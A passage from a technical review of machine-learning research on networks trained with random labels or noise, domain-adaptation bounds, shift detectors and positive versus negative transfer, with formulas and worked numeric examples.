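where $a$ is the limiting number of presentations given above and $b$ is about 75,000 in all three conditions. They suggest that unrelated examples help each other. But with 128 examples per update, the second term always amounts to about 590 updates, so the formula would also fit a fixed start-up cost that matters less in a longer epoch. The effect also appeared for random labels when the researchers kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant, but they increased the learning rate with the dataset in that test. The cause remains open.

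Memorising networks also disagree with one another on new images. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from different starting weights. The networks agreed on the training images, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. With true labels, disagreement stayed low. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had summarised a similar result as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize".

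### Simplicity as an alternative explanation

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (August 2026), the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that the random-label experiments don't contradict the classical theorems of learning theory. The theorems guarantee a small gap between training and test error when a model class has low capacity. They don't imply a large gap when capacity is high, so they are consistent with large networks doing well but don't explain it.

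Sterkenburg and colleagues reject the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could represent, which could be used to defend the classical explanation. If training could reach only simple models, the training error on the random labels would have stayed high, and it did not.

According to many newer explanations, training is biased toward the simplest of the models that fit the data, such as the smoothest one or the one with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this applies "simple" to individual models, whereas the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no comparable theorem for individual models. A model's simplicity also depends on how it is described. For example, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable number, but as a class they have infinite capacity.

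Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a method that selects the smallest weights that reproduce all the training labels. When they first transformed the raw pixels into wave patterns, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. The error could fall even though the weights grew because weight sizes aren't directly comparable across representations.

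Some generalization bounds apply to individual networks and give informative values. However, Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that these bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data also have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand. This assumption about the data is necessary because a preference for simple models cannot lower the test error when labels are random and no rule links them to the images.

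### Faster training after random labels

Random labels remove the link between photographs and their classes but leave the photographs unchanged. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) cites work by Ketha and Ramaswamy showing that networks that memorise shuffled labels can keep information about the true classes in their inner layers. Such networks may therefore have learned something useful for another task.

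Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, tested whether training on random labels helps a network learn from other images in the same dataset. In one experiment, they trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images. The second stage was faster than training from scratch, both with true labels and with new random ones. But with true labels, the final test accuracy was lower after pre-training than after training from scratch.

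Pre-training usually makes the weights larger, and larger weights alone can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues therefore scaled each layer's weights back to their initial size before the second stage in most of their experiments. Much of the remaining gain came from the directions in which the weights varied.

Small patches of a photograph also vary more in some directions than in others. For example, brightness usually varies across the whole patch together, while a checkerboard pattern is rare. The covariance matrix of the patches records this variation, and its eigenvectors are the principal directions. Maennel and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the covariance of the first-layer weights comes to have the same principal directions. A simplified version of their argument runs as follows:

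1. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Reversing their sign along one principal direction leaves the distribution unchanged.
2. The random labels don't depend on the inputs, and the initial weights favour no direction. The reversal therefore changes neither.
3. Training on the reversed inputs must then produce weights with the same distribution as before, but also with their sign reversed along that direction.
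4. The covariance between the weights along that direction and those along any other principal direction must equal its own negative, so it is zero.

The principal directions of the data are therefore also principal directions of the weights. The proof doesn't determine how strongly the weights vary along each direction. Experiments on photographs showed approximate alignment even with true labels, probably because a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains little information about the class.

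To test whether alignment caused the faster training, the researchers replaced the learned filters of a small network with random ones that had the same covariance. This recovered almost the entire gain. They also computed starting weights for three convolutional layers from the images alone, without any pre-training. Training accuracy after 100 updates was 41% with these weights, compared with 31% with ordinary starting weights. This improvement matched the effect of transferring the same three layers from a network trained on random labels, which is strong evidence that alignment explains the faster training in small networks.

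Later layers can hide the benefit of pre-training. When the researchers pre-trained VGG16 with slightly larger starting weights and 50 random classes instead of 5, the second stage became slower than training from scratch. Many units in the later layers had specialised in the first task and stopped responding soon after the switch. These units output zero when their input is negative, and they receive no training signal while their output is zero. Adding units to a smaller network reduced the harm.

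The evidence for large networks is weaker. In one set of ImageNet experiments, ResNet18 was the only architecture that trained faster after pre-training, and larger weights may explain that result. Maennel and colleagues did not rescale ResNet18's weights because it was unclear how to do so without changing the network's predictions.

### How much later training the noise replaces

Yu and Guth measured the gain in epochs and went further by using a source without any photographs. Their network had six convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer, which combines all the features into scores for the ten classes. The target was always the CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. The S-shaped rise in accuracy roughly follows

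$$A(t) = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of epochs and $k$ sets the steepness. The midpoint $t_0$, at which accuracy is 55%, summarises how long training takes. The researchers saved the network at many stages of pre-training, continued from each saved version on the target, and compared the midpoints.

| Pre-training data | Effect on the midpoint for the target |
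|---|---|
| The same photographs with different random labels | After a warm-up of about 5 epochs, falls by about 1 epoch per pre-training epoch |
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels | Falls slightly faster than that |
| Fixed random-pixel images with random labels | Falls sharply in the first few epochs, then levels off and rises slightly |
| Photographs with new random labels every epoch | Stays later than without pre-training |
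| New random-pixel images every epoch | Falls, but less than with fixed images |

If each epoch of pre-training saves only one later epoch, the total doesn't fall. With made-up numbers, suppose the midpoint is 30 epochs without pre-training, the first 5 epochs of pre-training save nothing, and each one after that saves one epoch. After 15 epochs of pre-training, the midpoint on the target falls to 20, but the total rises to 35. For a time, random pixels saved more training time than the same number of epochs on the target itself, even though they contain no edges, textures or objects. In the same made-up example, if 4 epochs on random pixels saved 8 later ones, the total would fall from 30 to 26.

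Training on random pixels made later training faster even when the researchers redrew the pixels every epoch and training accuracy stayed at chance, so the network did not need to fit the pixels to benefit. When they redrew the labels of the photographs instead, the transfer disappeared. Yu and Guth attribute the difference to the conflict between successive sets of labels, which does not arise when the images are new.

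These two tests also use different images, so they don't isolate the effect of conflicting labels. An experimenter could isolate it by keeping a set of random-pixel images fixed and redrawing only their labels. If conflicting labels are the cause, the transfer should disappear here too.

### Which weights make later training faster

Yu and Guth tested which weights produced the gain by keeping one type of weight at a time from the pre-trained network and resetting all the others to their initial values. The final layer and the convolutional layers each preserved a substantial part of the gain, while the scaling parameters of the normalisation steps contributed little on their own. The table shows how much the overall size of each type of weight grew during pre-training.

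| Type of weight | After 45 epochs on random labels | After 15 epochs on random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |
| Convolutional | 1.14 times | 1.19 times |
| Final layer | 23.70 times | 14.40 times |

Large final-layer weights can speed up training without containing any useful knowledge. If $h$ is the list of features entering the final layer and $W$ is the layer's weights, the class scores are $Wh$. Backpropagation sends the error $\delta$ in the scores to the earlier layers as $W^\top\delta$. If $W$ is 20 times larger, this signal is 20 times larger for the same error, so the earlier layers change more with each update, much as they would with a higher learning rate.

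Yu and Guth tested this by scaling the final layer's weights back to their initial size, which eliminated that layer's contribution to the transfer. Rescaling the convolutional weights made almost no difference after pre-training on random labels. After pre-training on random pixels, it weakened their contribution but did not remove it. The convolutional layers must therefore transfer something besides the size of their weights.

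The researchers then checked whether this was the covariance, as Maennel and colleagues had proposed. They arranged the weights of each layer in a matrix with $n$ rows and split it into three factors:

$$W = USV^\top, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}W^\top W = V\frac{S^2}{n}V^\top.$$

The covariance $C$ depends on $S$ and $V$ but not on $U$. When Yu and Guth reset $S$ and $V$, the transfer disappeared. When they reset only $U$, some of it remained, as long as they also adjusted each layer to the changed output of the previous layer. For about the first 10 epochs of pre-training, keeping only the covariance worked better than keeping the full convolutional weights. After that, its benefit stopped growing while that of the full weights kept growing, so the covariance explains only part of the transfer.

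Alignment with the images can hardly explain the gain from random pixels. Independent pixels vary about equally in every direction, so the first layer has no principal directions to match. By the symmetry argument above, the covariance of the first-layer weights should also have no preferred directions, just as before training. Any useful structure probably arises in later layers, whose inputs are no longer independent, but Yu and Guth did not test the layers separately.

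The experiments used one architecture and one photographic dataset, and measured only training speed. The target labels were random throughout, so the results cannot show whether pre-training on random pixels would raise or lower accuracy on new photographs with true labels.

### Controls for claims about transfer

Since a network can fit a target faster after training on pure noise, faster fitting isn't evidence that source and target share content. An experimenter who wants to show that they do needs several controls:

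- **A noise source.** Pre-train a copy of the network on random pixels with random labels for the same number of updates. This shows how much of the gain occurs without any content.
- **Equal weight scale.** Return every layer to its initial size before training on the target, and try several learning rates for the network that starts from scratch.
- **Random target labels.** Repeat the test on the target images with random labels. If pre-training saves as much time there, the gain does not depend on knowledge of the classes.
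- **New target examples.** Measure accuracy on images the network did not train on, since training accuracy can rise through memorisation alone.

Suppose a network needs 20 epochs to reach 95% accuracy on new rotated digits when trained from scratch, 14 after pre-training on random pixels, and 11 after pre-training on upright digits, with the same weight scale in all three cases. Pre-training on upright digits saves 9 epochs, but pre-training on random pixels saves 6 of those. Only the remaining 3 are evidence that the network reused something it had learned from the digits.

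## Can divergences, bounds and shift detectors tell a realistic target from a random one?

Divergences, bounds and shift detectors can't reliably tell a realistic target from a random one. Most of them compare only the inputs, so they flag random pixels as very different from digits but can give rotated digits almost the same score. They also miss random labels on ordinary digit images, because the images haven't changed. An experimenter needs labelled target examples, some of them kept out of training, to find out whether a target contains anything to learn.

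### The classical bound

Many of these tools go back to a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published in 2007 and extended in 2010. It gives an upper limit on a model's target error without measuring that error directly:

$$R_T(h) \leq \hat{R}_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda + \text{sampling term}.$$

- $\hat{R}_S(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the source sample.
- $d(S,T)$ is the divergence, which measures how easily models of a given class can tell source inputs from target inputs.
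- $\lambda$ is the adaptability, the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single model of the class can reach. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- The sampling term allows for chance differences between the samples and the distributions behind them. It shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence is the largest difference between how often two models disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target:

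$$d(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'} \left|\Pr_S(h(X) \neq h'(X)) - \Pr_T(h(X) \neq h'(X))\right|.$$

If two networks disagree on 2% of upright digits and 80% of rotated ones, the divergence, which cannot exceed 1, is at least 0.78. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) defines the divergence as twice this value and halves it in the bound, which gives the same result.

Leaving out the sampling term, the proof takes four steps:

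1. Pick any second model $\eta$. If $h$ mislabels a target image, either $h$ and $\eta$ disagree on it or $\eta$ mislabels it too. The target error of $h$ is therefore at most the disagreement between the two models on the target plus the target error of $\eta$.
2. The disagreement on the target is at most the disagreement on the source plus the divergence.
3. On the source, the two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.
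4. Add these limits together and choose the $\eta$ with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is $\lambda$.

Target labels enter the right-hand side only through $\lambda$. If the labels are meaningless, no other term can show it.

### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can try every pair of networks, so Sicilia and colleagues turn the search into a classification task. They train two networks together to agree on source images and disagree on target images. If the trained networks disagree on 5% of the source images and 90% of the target images, the estimated divergence is 0.85. They then repeat the training with source and target reversed and keep the larger value.

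Training requires a disagreement score that is positive whenever the two networks give their highest class scores to different labels. The program makes all the class scores positive, then multiplies each one from the first network by each one from the second. If both networks give their highest score to the same digit, the largest product comes from a matching pair of labels. Otherwise it comes from a mismatched pair, and the disagreement score is that product minus the largest matching product.

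The search may miss the best pair of networks, and a poorly trained pair makes the shift look smaller than it is. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that approximating a maximum this way gives a lower limit on the divergence, whereas a guarantee needs an upper limit.

The largest disagreement may also come from two networks that nobody would use. Sicilia and colleagues therefore propose a model-dependent divergence, which fixes one network as the model whose target error matters and varies only the other. To estimate it, they train a new network to match the fixed model's predictions on one sample and to predict the fixed model's second-ranked label on the other. If the search is perfect, the result cannot exceed the model-independent divergence.

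Their bound applies to any number of classes and uses a sampling term that depends on the trained model:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\sqrt{4m} - \ln\delta}{2m}}.$$

Here $P$ is a reference distribution over networks, $Q$ is the distribution after training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. There are $m$ target images, and the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With 60,000 images, $\delta = 0.05$ and a KL of 600, the term is about 0.07. With a KL of 46,000 it is about 0.62, which makes the guarantee nearly useless even before the other terms are added.

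### What 12,000 models showed

Sicilia and colleagues tested their estimates on more than 12,000 models. Besides the digits, they used pictures in different styles (PACS and Office-Home), Amazon product reviews, and pairs of passages whose logical relation a model has to name. Some of the source and target samples were random halves of the same dataset, so the tests included pairs with hardly any shift.

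For each pair, they compared the estimated divergence with the error gap between source and target. The table gives Spearman rank correlations. A value of 1 means the divergence ranks all the cases in the same order as the error gap, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| | All data | Digits | Text relations | PACS and Office-Home | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-independent divergence | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
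| Model-dependent divergence | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

On all data, a statistic designed for shift detection scored 0.29, and Germain and colleagues' divergence for two-class problems scored 0.27. The new estimates were clearly better on average, but neither version was better on every dataset.

The digits results are weak because many estimates lie close to 1, the maximum, which makes it hard to put the pairs in order. Some model-independent estimates were also close to 0 despite a larger error gap, which suggests that the search had failed. On PACS and Office-Home, the model-dependent estimates were often in the wrong order. One group of cases had a divergence near 1 and an error gap of about 0.4, while another had a divergence of about 0.8 and a gap of 0.6.

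We can learn little from these correlations about the random target in particular, because it accounts for only three of roughly 45 source–target pairs on the digits, one for each dataset, and the published correlations don't separate it from the rest.

Even a perfect prediction of the error gap would not identify the random target, because a network that has not been retrained can fail almost as badly on a task it could learn as on random labels. In Wu and He's experiment, for example, the house-number network misclassified 86% of digits rotated by 90 degrees, even though a network could learn to classify most of them correctly.

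### The random target in the bound

The terms of the bound can be worked out for the random target from their definitions. Sicilia and colleagues do not publish this calculation.

Every model has an expected error of 90% on fresh random labels, so the adaptability over the whole distribution is at least 0.9. For rotated digits, adaptability is low because one network can learn to classify both upright and rotated digits with few errors.

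Sicilia and colleagues replace this term with a sample version, sample adaptability, which is the smallest sum of errors that a single model can reach on the two datasets. A network large enough to memorise both the digit labels and the random labels can bring this sum close to zero, even for the random target.

Suppose the source error is 0.01 and the sampling term is 0.07. Let the divergence be 1, since many estimates on the digits came close to this value, and let the adaptability over the whole distribution be 0.05 for rotated digits and 0.91 for the random target. The bound is then 1.13 for rotated digits and 1.99 for the random target. If we use a sample adaptability of zero instead, the bound is 1.08 for both. An error cannot exceed 1, so none of these bounds guarantees anything.

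The next table extends the calculation to other targets, assuming that the network can memorise any set of labelled images in which no image appears with two different labels.

| Target | Divergence in the whole distribution | Adaptability in the whole distribution | Adaptability on the sample | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated handwritten digits | High | Low | Near 0 | Low |
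| Random pixels with random labels | Near 1 | About 0.9 | Near 0 | 90% |
| New digit images with random labels | 0 | About 0.9 | Near 0 | 90% |
| The source images with random labels | 0 | About 0.9 | About 0.9 | 90% |
| The source images with every label raised by one (9 becomes 0) | 0 | About 1 | 1 | Near 0 |

When source and target contain the same images, a model can't fit both the source labels and the random target labels by memorising them. Each image has two labels, which differ about 90% of the time, and when they differ, a model that gives one answer per image must get at least one wrong. Reusing the source images with random labels is therefore a better negative control for sample adaptability than using random pixels.

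The last row shows that a high adaptability value doesn't prove a target is meaningless. Raising every label by one gives a value of 1, higher than for random labels, although a network trained on the new labels could learn them as easily as the old ones. Adaptability measures whether one model can fit both datasets, so we need the target's own error floor, in the last column, to tell whether the target can be learned at all.

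In the sample version of the bound, any model's error gap on the samples is at most the sample adaptability plus the divergence between the samples. A digit classifier has an error gap of about 0.9 on new digit images with random labels. If the sample adaptability is near 0, the divergence must be at least about 0.9, even though both samples come from the same distribution of images. Two networks can reach such a value by memorising which images belong to which sample. This may be one reason why so many estimates on the digits are near 1, since the method measures disagreement on the same images it used for training.

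The published adaptability results fit this account. Sicilia and colleagues report that the sample values were often close to 0, that PACS and Office-Home had the larger values among the image datasets, and that most values above about 0.3 came from text. The digit results included random targets, which would have had the highest values of all the image data if their values had been near 0.9.

Sicilia and colleagues see the many small values as support for the common assumption that adaptability is small in practice. But a small value for the random target shows only that the network can memorise. They also estimated adaptability for the whole distribution, training on 80% of the examples and measuring errors on the held-out 20%. These estimates were more spread out, and many were large. They prefer the sample version because its results are easier to interpret. The held-out version is better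 for recognising a random target, because it would give about 0.9 plus the source error and a safety margin, which is only about 0.03 for datasets the size of MNIST.

One other quantity in the study also fails to detect meaningless labels. To avoid estimating the divergence for hundreds of networks drawn from $Q$, the researchers use a single central network and add a correction for the difference between its error and the average error of the others. The correction averaged only 0.007 in more than 4,000 experiments. It would also be small on fresh random examples, because every network has an error of about 90% there.

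### Why unlabelled target images cannot settle the matter

Suppose an experimenter has labelled digits as the source and new, unlabelled digits as the target. If the missing labels are correct, a good classifier has an error of 1%. If they are random, the same classifier has an error of 90%. The experimenter sees the same data in both cases, so any method that uses only these data gives the same answer. An estimate of the target error must therefore be wrong by at least 44.5 percentage points in one case, and an upper bound that holds in both must be at least 90%.

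Larger unlabelled samples or better networks don't help. The usual response is to assume covariate shift, meaning that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. This assumption rules out random labels on ordinary digits, but Breitholtz and Johansson stress that nobody can verify it statistically, at least without target labels.

The covariate shift assumption doesn't even rule out random pixels with random labels. The source contains no images of static, so random labels for them are consistent with it. Sicilia and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ben-David and colleagues that covariate shift alone is not enough for successful adaptation. Germain and colleagues likewise note that adaptation can be impossible even under strong assumptions.

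A second assumption, overlap, closes this gap by requiring that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Random pixels violate it, but so do upside-down digits if the source contains only upright ones. Overlap therefore excludes some targets that a network could learn, as well as the unlearnable random one.

A modest number of target labels gives much better evidence. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on some labelled target images and tests it on 100 others. A network that guesses gets about 10 right, with a standard deviation of 3. If the network gets 25 right, which is five standard deviations higher, the labels almost certainly follow some rule. A score of 10 is harder to interpret, because the labels may follow a rule that the network was too weak to learn or that the training set was too small to teach.

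### When matching the features makes things worse

The bound suggests that adaptation can be improved by changing the network's internal features until they are similar for source and target images. The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. One part of the network learns to classify the source images, and a second part learns to predict from the features which dataset an image came from. The feature layers are trained to reduce the first part's errors and increase the second's.

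This lowers the divergence between the features, but it can raise the adaptability term, which the method can't measure. In an extreme case, the network gives every image of random pixels the features of some digit, with each digit as common as in the source. The classifier's source error can stay at 1%, and the divergence between the features is zero. Adaptation has succeeded by these two measures, but the error on the random target is still 90%.

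Differences in label frequencies cause a similar problem with real images. About 19% of SVHN's training images show a 1, compared with about 11% of MNIST's. If the features have the same distribution in both datasets, the classifier must predict "1" equally often in both. Its error rate on each dataset is at least the gap between that frequency and the dataset's true frequency of 1s, so the two error rates add up to at least 8 percentage points. For example, if it predicts "1" 19% of the time, at least 8% of its MNIST predictions are wrong. Sicilia and colleagues cite 2019 work by Zhao and colleagues on such failures, and they chose the digits for their DANN experiments because the label frequencies differ.

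In those experiments, DANN reduced the model-dependent divergence, but less than one might expect. The researchers varied how strongly they held the networks to the reference distribution. Networks that moved further from it had a low sample adaptability more consistently, but DANN reduced their divergence less, so low adaptability and low divergence appear to be competing aims. Target error still fell in many cases, so matching features risks these failures but does not always cause them.

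### Bounds that an experimenter can compute

Breitholtz and Johansson looked for guarantees that work without target labels. They reviewed 25 published bounds and discarded those that require an impractical search over all networks or contain an unknown term such as adaptability. They adapted the remaining three where necessary and added a fourth, which needs target labels, for comparison.

They also built two tasks that guarantee overlap and covariate shift. The first mixes ordinary MNIST with MNIST-M, a version with photographic patches blended into the digits. The source includes one twelfth of the MNIST-M images of 0, two twelfths of the MNIST-M images of 1, and so on. The remaining images form the target. The network has to classify each digit as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The second task uses chest X-rays from two collections, mixed in different proportions.

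Even under these favourable conditions, all four bounds were above 1 at first, mainly because of the sampling term. This term was large because training moves a network's weights far from any reference distribution chosen in advance. When the researchers fitted the reference distribution to part of the training data and evaluated the bounds on the rest, some of the bounds fell below 1. Both tasks have two classes, so random guessing gives an error of about 50%, and a bound has to fall well below 1 to be informative.

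The tightest bound that didn't need target labels used importance weighting. It multiplies the loss on each source image by

$$w(x) = \frac{T(x)}{S(x)},$$

where $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the frequencies of image $x$ in the target and the source. An error on an image that is three times as common in the target counts three times. Under covariate shift and overlap, the average weighted source error equals the target error. The researchers assumed that they knew the weights exactly, which experimenters seldom do.

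The bound also multiplies the sampling term by the largest weight, which was about 11 in both tasks. If the target contains images that never occur in the source, the weight is infinite and the bound fails. This happens with random pixels and with digits at angles missing from the source, so the most useful computable bound still can't tell a realistic target from a random one.

### Detecting a shift

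A shift detector tests whether two sets of inputs come from the same distribution. It may compare the raw images, a network's internal features or its outputs. A low p-value means that differences as large as those observed would be rare if the two distributions were identical.

Pure noise is a very easy test for a detector. If average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.04 across digit images, an image of uniformly random pixels is about nine standard deviations brighter than a typical digit, so a detector can notice the change from a single image.

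Suppose that a new scanner makes the digits brighter by 0.004, a tenth of a standard deviation. A test of average brightness needs about 1,570 images from each scanner to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With only a few hundred images from each, a detector that always recognises static may therefore miss the change, so passing the noise test shows only that the detector isn't broken.

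Tests at several strengths are more informative because an experimenter can vary the strength and the number of images to find the smallest change a detector can pick up. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) tested detectors on simulated shifts that included noise and image transformations. The window-based detection paper follows the same approach with graded rotations and noise levels.

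Detecting a change still doesn't measure how much harm it does. With enough images, a good detector will flag a slight brightening that doesn't affect a single prediction, but no number of images will make it flag random labels on ordinary digits, because the inputs have the same distribution. The shift-detection statistic and the error gap can be only loosely related in practice, as their correlation of 0.29 shows.

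### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate target accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source images above it equals the model's accuracy on them. Its estimate of target accuracy is then the share of unlabelled target images above the same threshold. If a model is right on 95% of the source images, ATC also predicts about 95% for new digits from the same source, even if their labels are random. On random pixels, the estimate depends on how confident the model happens to be.

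Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, go further and use no target data at all. Their method scores a model by comparing its outputs for related and unrelated source images:

$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{SV}{AV}.$$

$SV$ is the average squared difference between a model's outputs for two related images, such as two X-rays of the same patient or two photographs from the same class. $AV$ is the same average for unrelated images. If $SV$ is 0.02 and $AV$ is 0.10, the score is 0.8. A high score means the outputs depend mostly on the patient or the class rather than on incidental differences between the images.

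The researchers scored 44 chest X-ray models on a large American collection, using 2,000 pairs of each kind. They compared the ranking with the models' AUROC on four other collections. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with a disease than to a random image without it.

| Ranking method | VinDr-CXR | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | RSNA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
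| STAMP | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.311 | 0.715 |
| AUROC on the source | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.291 | 0.727 |
| ATC | 0.448 | 0.442 | 0.402 | 0.229 | 0.380 |

The values are rank correlations with performance on the new collection. STAMP did much better than ATC, but ranking the models by their performance on labelled source images did slightly better still. STAMP does add some information, since its correlation on VinDr-CXR was still 0.545 after controlling for source performance. The comparison is a little unfair to ATC, which estimates one model's accuracy on a particular target, while STAMP only ranks models. STAMP's value on RSNA was low because that collection tests only for pneumonia, and a version of the score restricted to pneumonia reached 0.663.

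On photographs, the correlation across 27 models ranged from 0.905 on the computed corruptions of ImageNet-C to 0.984 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. With ImageNet accuracy held constant, these two correlations fell to 0.662 and 0.949.

The theory behind the score assumes covariate shift and gives an approximate upper limit on the target error of $4(1 - \text{STAMP})/\text{STAMP}$ plus a term for the size of the shift. The 31 X-ray models with ordinary supervised training had an average score of 0.786, which makes the first term alone about 1.09. Like the other bounds, this limit is too loose to guarantee anything, even though the ranking works well.

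STAMP can't distinguish a realistic target from a random one, because it uses no information about the target. It gives a model the same score whether the next images come from another hospital, a scanner that rotates them or a random number generator. On random labels, all the models have the same expected error, so a ranking could be right only by chance.

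## How far can a target be transformed before source data stop helping?

The limit depends on how much target data the learner has and what it reuses from the source. When labelled target images are scarce, adding a few images rotated by a large angle to the training data can still lower the target error, but adding thousands can raise it. The source model's features can remain useful even after a transformation that makes its predictions worthless.

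### Measuring positive and negative transfer

The rotation tests described earlier mostly left the source model unchanged. Here the learner trains on source and target data, either together or in turn. The effect of the source data is the change in target error that they cause:

$$G = R_T(h_T) - R_T(h_{S+T}).$$

The model $h_T$ trains on the target examples alone, and $h_{S+T}$ trains on the same examples plus the source data. $R_T$ is the error on new target examples. The source data have helped if $G$ is above zero (positive transfer) and done harm if it is below zero (negative transfer).

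Here is a made-up example with 100 upright photographs as the target and rotated photographs as the source.

| Rotated photographs added | Error on upright photographs | $G$ in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 500 | 26% | +4 |
| 2,000 | 28% | +2 |
| 5,000 | 33% | −3 |

The error is higher with 2,000 rotated photographs than with 500, but transfer is still positive. Transfer is negative only when the error rises above its starting point, so a rising error curve alone doesn't prove negative transfer.

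### Why a little source data can help when a lot hurts

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain such curves with an example in which each input is a single number. The target has two classes with averages $-\mu$ and $\mu$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. The source has the same two classes, but every value is higher by $\Delta$. The learner can't distinguish source examples from target examples. It averages each class and places its decision threshold halfway between the two averages.

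The best threshold for the target is 0. With $n$ target examples and $m$ source examples, the average squared error of the learner's threshold is

$$\left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as the source data move the threshold towards $\Delta$. The second is the variance, which shrinks with every added example.

Without source data, the squared error is $\sigma^2/n$, and with unlimited source data it is $\Delta^2$. Unlimited source data therefore improves the threshold only if the shift $\Delta$ is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Quadrupling the number of target examples halves this limit. A few source examples can still help when the shift is larger, because they reduce the variance immediately and add very little bias at first.

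The paper also derives a formula for the share of target examples that the learner mislabels. The table applies it to four target examples, with $\mu = \sigma = 1$. The lowest possible error is 15.9%.

| Source examples | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.6 | Shift of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.2% | 22.8% |
| 40 | 16.5% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| 400 | 16.4% | 19.9% | 34.6% |

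The middle column shows both effects: four source examples help slightly, and 40 do harm.

The dip can be extremely small. The paper's main example has 100 target examples, class averages of −5 and 5, a standard deviation of 10 and a shift of 1.6. By the same formula, the error is 30.94% without source data, 30.93% with 25 source examples and 31.02% with 500. The example proves that the error can fall and then rise, but not that the effect matters in practice.

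### Adding rotated photographs to upright ones

De Silva and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image networks. In one experiment, the target task was to tell birds from cats in upright CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 labelled examples. The source data were other bird and cat photographs, all rotated by one fixed angle of up to 135 degrees. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

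At small angles, adding more rotated photographs kept lowering the error on upright ones. At larger angles, the error fell and then rose. At 60 and 135 degrees, it was higher with 2,000 rotated photographs than with a smaller number. The clearest negative transfer came from a smaller network with about 120,000 weights, which had a higher error with 5,000 photographs rotated by 135 degrees than with no rotated photographs.

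The results on MNIST were similar, with 100 upright digits as the target and larger angles causing the rise. With the source fixed at 30 degrees, the dip appeared when upright digits were scarce and weakened or vanished when there were more, as the one-dimensional example predicts. Blurred photographs of frogs and horses gave the same pattern as rotated birds and cats. Lightly blurred images kept helping, while heavily blurred ones eventually raised the error.

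The bias-variance explanation is plausible for networks, but the researchers measured bias and variance only in the one-dimensional example, where a single threshold has to serve both datasets. A network could learn to recognise birds at both angles without losing accuracy on either. The imbalance in the training data is a likelier problem. With 2,000 rotated photographs and 100 upright ones, about 95% of the average training loss comes from the rotated images.

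A learner that knows which examples are which can correct this balance by minimising

$$\alpha \hat{R}_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\hat{R}_S(h),$$

where $\hat{R}_T$ and $\hat{R}_S$ are the average losses on the target and source examples. On pairs of different CIFAR-10 tasks, a well-chosen weight $\alpha$ removed the rise in error. The best weight was close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even very different source data had some value. However, choosing the weight requires additional labelled target examples, which are scarce in exactly the situations where source data are most useful.

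Without this knowledge, the usual remedies were not enough. In another test, the researchers first trained the network on 14,000 ImageNet photographs of birds and cats. They then trained it on the original bird and cat photographs mixed with ships and trucks, using the same two output labels for both pairs. Pretraining lowered the error overall, but the error still rose as they added ships and trucks.

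Adding source images from a shifted distribution doesn't always raise the error on the target. When the target was CIFAR-10 and the source was ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, more source images kept lowering the error, though more slowly than additional CIFAR-10 images did.

If the training set contains no target examples, more source data may not help either. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023), which includes CIFAR-10 targets rotated by 30 and 150 degrees, reports that the error on a strongly shifted target may not fall as the training data grow. Adding source data reduces the variance but can't remove a bias towards the source.

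### Learning tasks in turn

When a network learns tasks one after another, later training can also change its performance on earlier tasks. An ordinary network often gets worse at them, which researchers call forgetting. Vogelstein, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Ensembling for Synergistic Lifelong Learning with Quasilinear Complexity*, tried to make training on later tasks improve performance on earlier ones. The final version of the paper is titled *Simple Lifelong Learning Machines* (2025).

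The method trains a new set of decision trees, or a new network, on each task and keeps all the previous ones. Each task has its own output step, which combines the features from all the trees or networks. The method also stores the old labelled examples to learn how the new features relate to an old task's labels.

The researchers measure backward transfer, the effect of later tasks on an earlier one, as

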